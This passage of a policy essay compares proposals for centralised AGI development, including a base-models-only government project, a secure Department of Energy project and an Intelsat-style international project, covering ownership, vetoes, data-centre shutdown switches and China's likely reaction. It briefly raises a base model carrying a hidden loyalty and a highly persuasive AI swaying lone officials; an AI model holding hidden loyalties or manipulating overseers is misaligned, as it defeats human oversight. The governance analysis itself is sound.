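Some people say that centralisation is coming anyway, so it is best to prepare a good version of it. They expect that training will become too expensive for more than one developer, that one developer will pull decisively ahead, or that the government will take over once it understands the military stakes. *AI wars*, a column in Hindustan Times, argues that if the companies are right about superintelligence, its abilities may be so powerful that Washington will insist on monopolising them.

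Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned $500 billion and cost $200 billion to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies. The government can be deeply involved through contracts. It already keeps bomber designs secret while buying steel and electricity on the open market, and it could protect military uses of AI similarly. That would work less well if the base model were the weapon.

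The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes a government takeover look easier than it would be. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, argues that AI differs from the bomb in its political economy. The bomb came from state industrial policy. AI came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when much research funding had moved from governments to companies. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, and now depend increasingly on Wall Street. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

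A government that wanted to own the leading labs would have to pay their investors enormous sums. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, roughly 30 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. As owner, the government might find it easier than a company to stop development, since it would have no share price to protect. But state control does not remove the commercial interest in a race. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of this went to private contractors, who tried hard to keep US officials alarmed.

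### A project that only trains base models

If the trouble with a single project is that it would do everything, the government could limit its role. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that does only safety testing and pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Western developers would not race each other to build a stronger base model, and the public would still have a choice of products.

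The project's own staff and the officials above them would be best placed to misuse the system, because they would have the most capable model before anyone else. If they also built AI agents to speed up their research, they would have the automated workforce that an intelligence explosion requires. A rule limiting these agents to research would restrain them only while someone could enforce it.

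The companies could help enforce it, because they would have strong models of their own and a commercial reason to complain if the project withheld better ones. They would be less able to find a hidden loyalty, since all their products would come from the same base model and might share that loyalty. Congress could reduce this danger by letting outside experts inspect the training.

The project would look much like a full merger to Chinese officials. They would see the government gather the country's best chips for one purpose, and they could not tell from satellite photographs whether the staff were keeping to their remit. Chinese spies would also have more targets if the companies received the weights themselves rather than just access to a model on the project's computers.

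### A secure public-private project

*America's Superintelligence Project* proposes a project designed around security. The Harrises want a new data centre far from cities, because several teams have concluded, at least for now, that no one can make an existing one secure enough. They think the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project. The department would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command, and leave the technical work to the companies. Private investors would earn returns from models the project considered safe to sell. The government would pay for security and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

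The Harrises warn that a political appointee serving four years could end up with more power than any leader in history. They propose safeguards modeled on the rules for nuclear weapons, which balance speed, secrecy and democratic control. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and nobody could consult a highly persuasive AI alone. Overseers would talk directly to researchers as well as to the researchers' bosses, the law would protect whistleblowers, and the project would stop if its security or oversight was failing. The Harrises leave open how many people must approve a decision and which decisions count as major.

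*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. It also recommends written plans for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures would help more against a rogue manager than against the head of the project, who could dismiss the auditors unless a law protected their jobs.

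The need for secrecy weakens every check in this design. The Harrises say that the group in control has to stay small to prevent leaks, so few people would be able to object. They also recommend "no-year" funding, which lets the project keep unspent money after the budget year ends, and they acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power by granting it. The project would be safe from budget disputes, but legislators could no longer use the yearly vote to make it answer questions.

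This design would alarm China most. The Harrises accept that nobody could hide the project, and they expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. They also want the United States to run offensive operations from the beginning to delay China's progress. Chinese officials can read that recommendation and would have good reason to see the project as an attack that had already begun.

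The Harrises reply that China would sabotage private labs too, and that it is already pursuing superintelligence about as hard as it can. The evidence does not support the second claim, since China's leaders have put practical uses of AI first. The Harrises also think that credible democratic oversight would attract other countries to the American side. Such oversight might reassure Britain or Japan, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, because Congress answers to American voters.

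### An international project

MacAskill proposes that several governments own the project together. His plan is the main proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes that Forethought describes as work in progress. He bases it on Intelsat, an American-led organisation that governments founded in 1964 to build the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a few important decisions.

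The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares later. In the draft treaty, ownership determines votes:

| Owners | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
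| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies (companies have no vote) | 23% |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, which the United States and the other founders just reach together, with 67 per cent of the vote. Major decisions include which company builds the AGI, when to release a model, and what principles the AI must follow. Those principles should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

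If only voting shares count, the draft treaty has a flaw that would let the United States make every major decision without its allies' agreement. It would hold 52 of 77 votes, just over the two-thirds needed, before anyone had bought the last 23 per cent or if companies bought all of it. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard.

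The founders would have physical checks as well as votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders. MacAskill mentions one method that might let any six of the nine unlock a model, while any five could learn nothing from their parts. This protects a model in storage, but the project has to unlock the model to use it, and whoever runs the data centre then has a working copy.

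An American president would be the person most likely to misuse the system, and the allies would be the most likely to stop him. MacAskill suspects that the United States might not tolerate the switches. As a fallback, he suggests letting each founding country destroy only its own chips, which would leave the American ones running. The allies also have leverage outside the project, since the Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines. This would take time to have an effect, because a country can keep using the chips it already has.

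If China stayed in good standing, it would receive part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. China would have no switch and no part of the key. The members would decide whether it was still in good standing, and if it was not, they would cut it off from all trade related to AI. Beijing might prefer this to a project that Washington controlled alone, because the allies have their own reasons to fear American dominance. But if Beijing feared domination, it would still have to trust its rivals to keep their promise about its sovereignty.

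Intelsat is a weaker precedent for how such a project would end. Its members began negotiating permanent terms in 1969, and the terms took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Domestic satellites, regional systems and fibre-optic cables later competed with it, and it became a private company in 2001. MacAskill also wants temporary rules, with permanent ones replacing them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat could not overpower a member that left or built its own satellites, while an AGI project might be able to overpower a member that left or built a rival system. The AGI project would also begin by banning its competitors.

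Another note in the Forethought series proposes that the United States pause its most advanced AI work for one month when AI reaches agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. China could take part in those talks without first joining an American project. But a month is very short, given that Intelsat's members took about four years to agree on satellites.

MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to an American one or private development. He worries that an international project would be bureaucratic and would concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI do what people want.

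### Comparing the designs

A government can do some things that companies will not or cannot do, such as catching foreign spies and stopping every lab at once, but it does not need to merge the labs to do them. The sixth premise therefore supports government security and regulation fairly well. It is a weak argument for a single national project, which might be slower and would have fewer people able to stop its leaders.

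| Design | Speed | Security against theft | China's likely reaction | Checks at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Competition speeds up work, but the companies divide the chips | More targets; depends on the standards the government enforces | Keeps competing with the companies, but sees less sign of a state bid for dominance | Companies can expose one another, unless one pulls far ahead |
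| One project for base models only | Pools chips for training; bureaucracy could use up the gain | One training project, but many companies may handle its models | Probably treats it as a full merger | Companies have strong models, but the project has the best one first |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Pools money and talent, but needs a new data centre first | The strongest protection, and the most tempting target | Speeds up, steals and sabotages, with American offensive operations as a further reason | Several people approve major decisions, but in a small and secret group |
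| International project | Shares costs and secures chip supplies; major decisions take longer | Founders split stored models between them, but several countries must guard data centres | Might accept profits and access, but has no control and may still race | Allies can block major decisions if the treaty has the founders' veto; the United States makes the rest alone |
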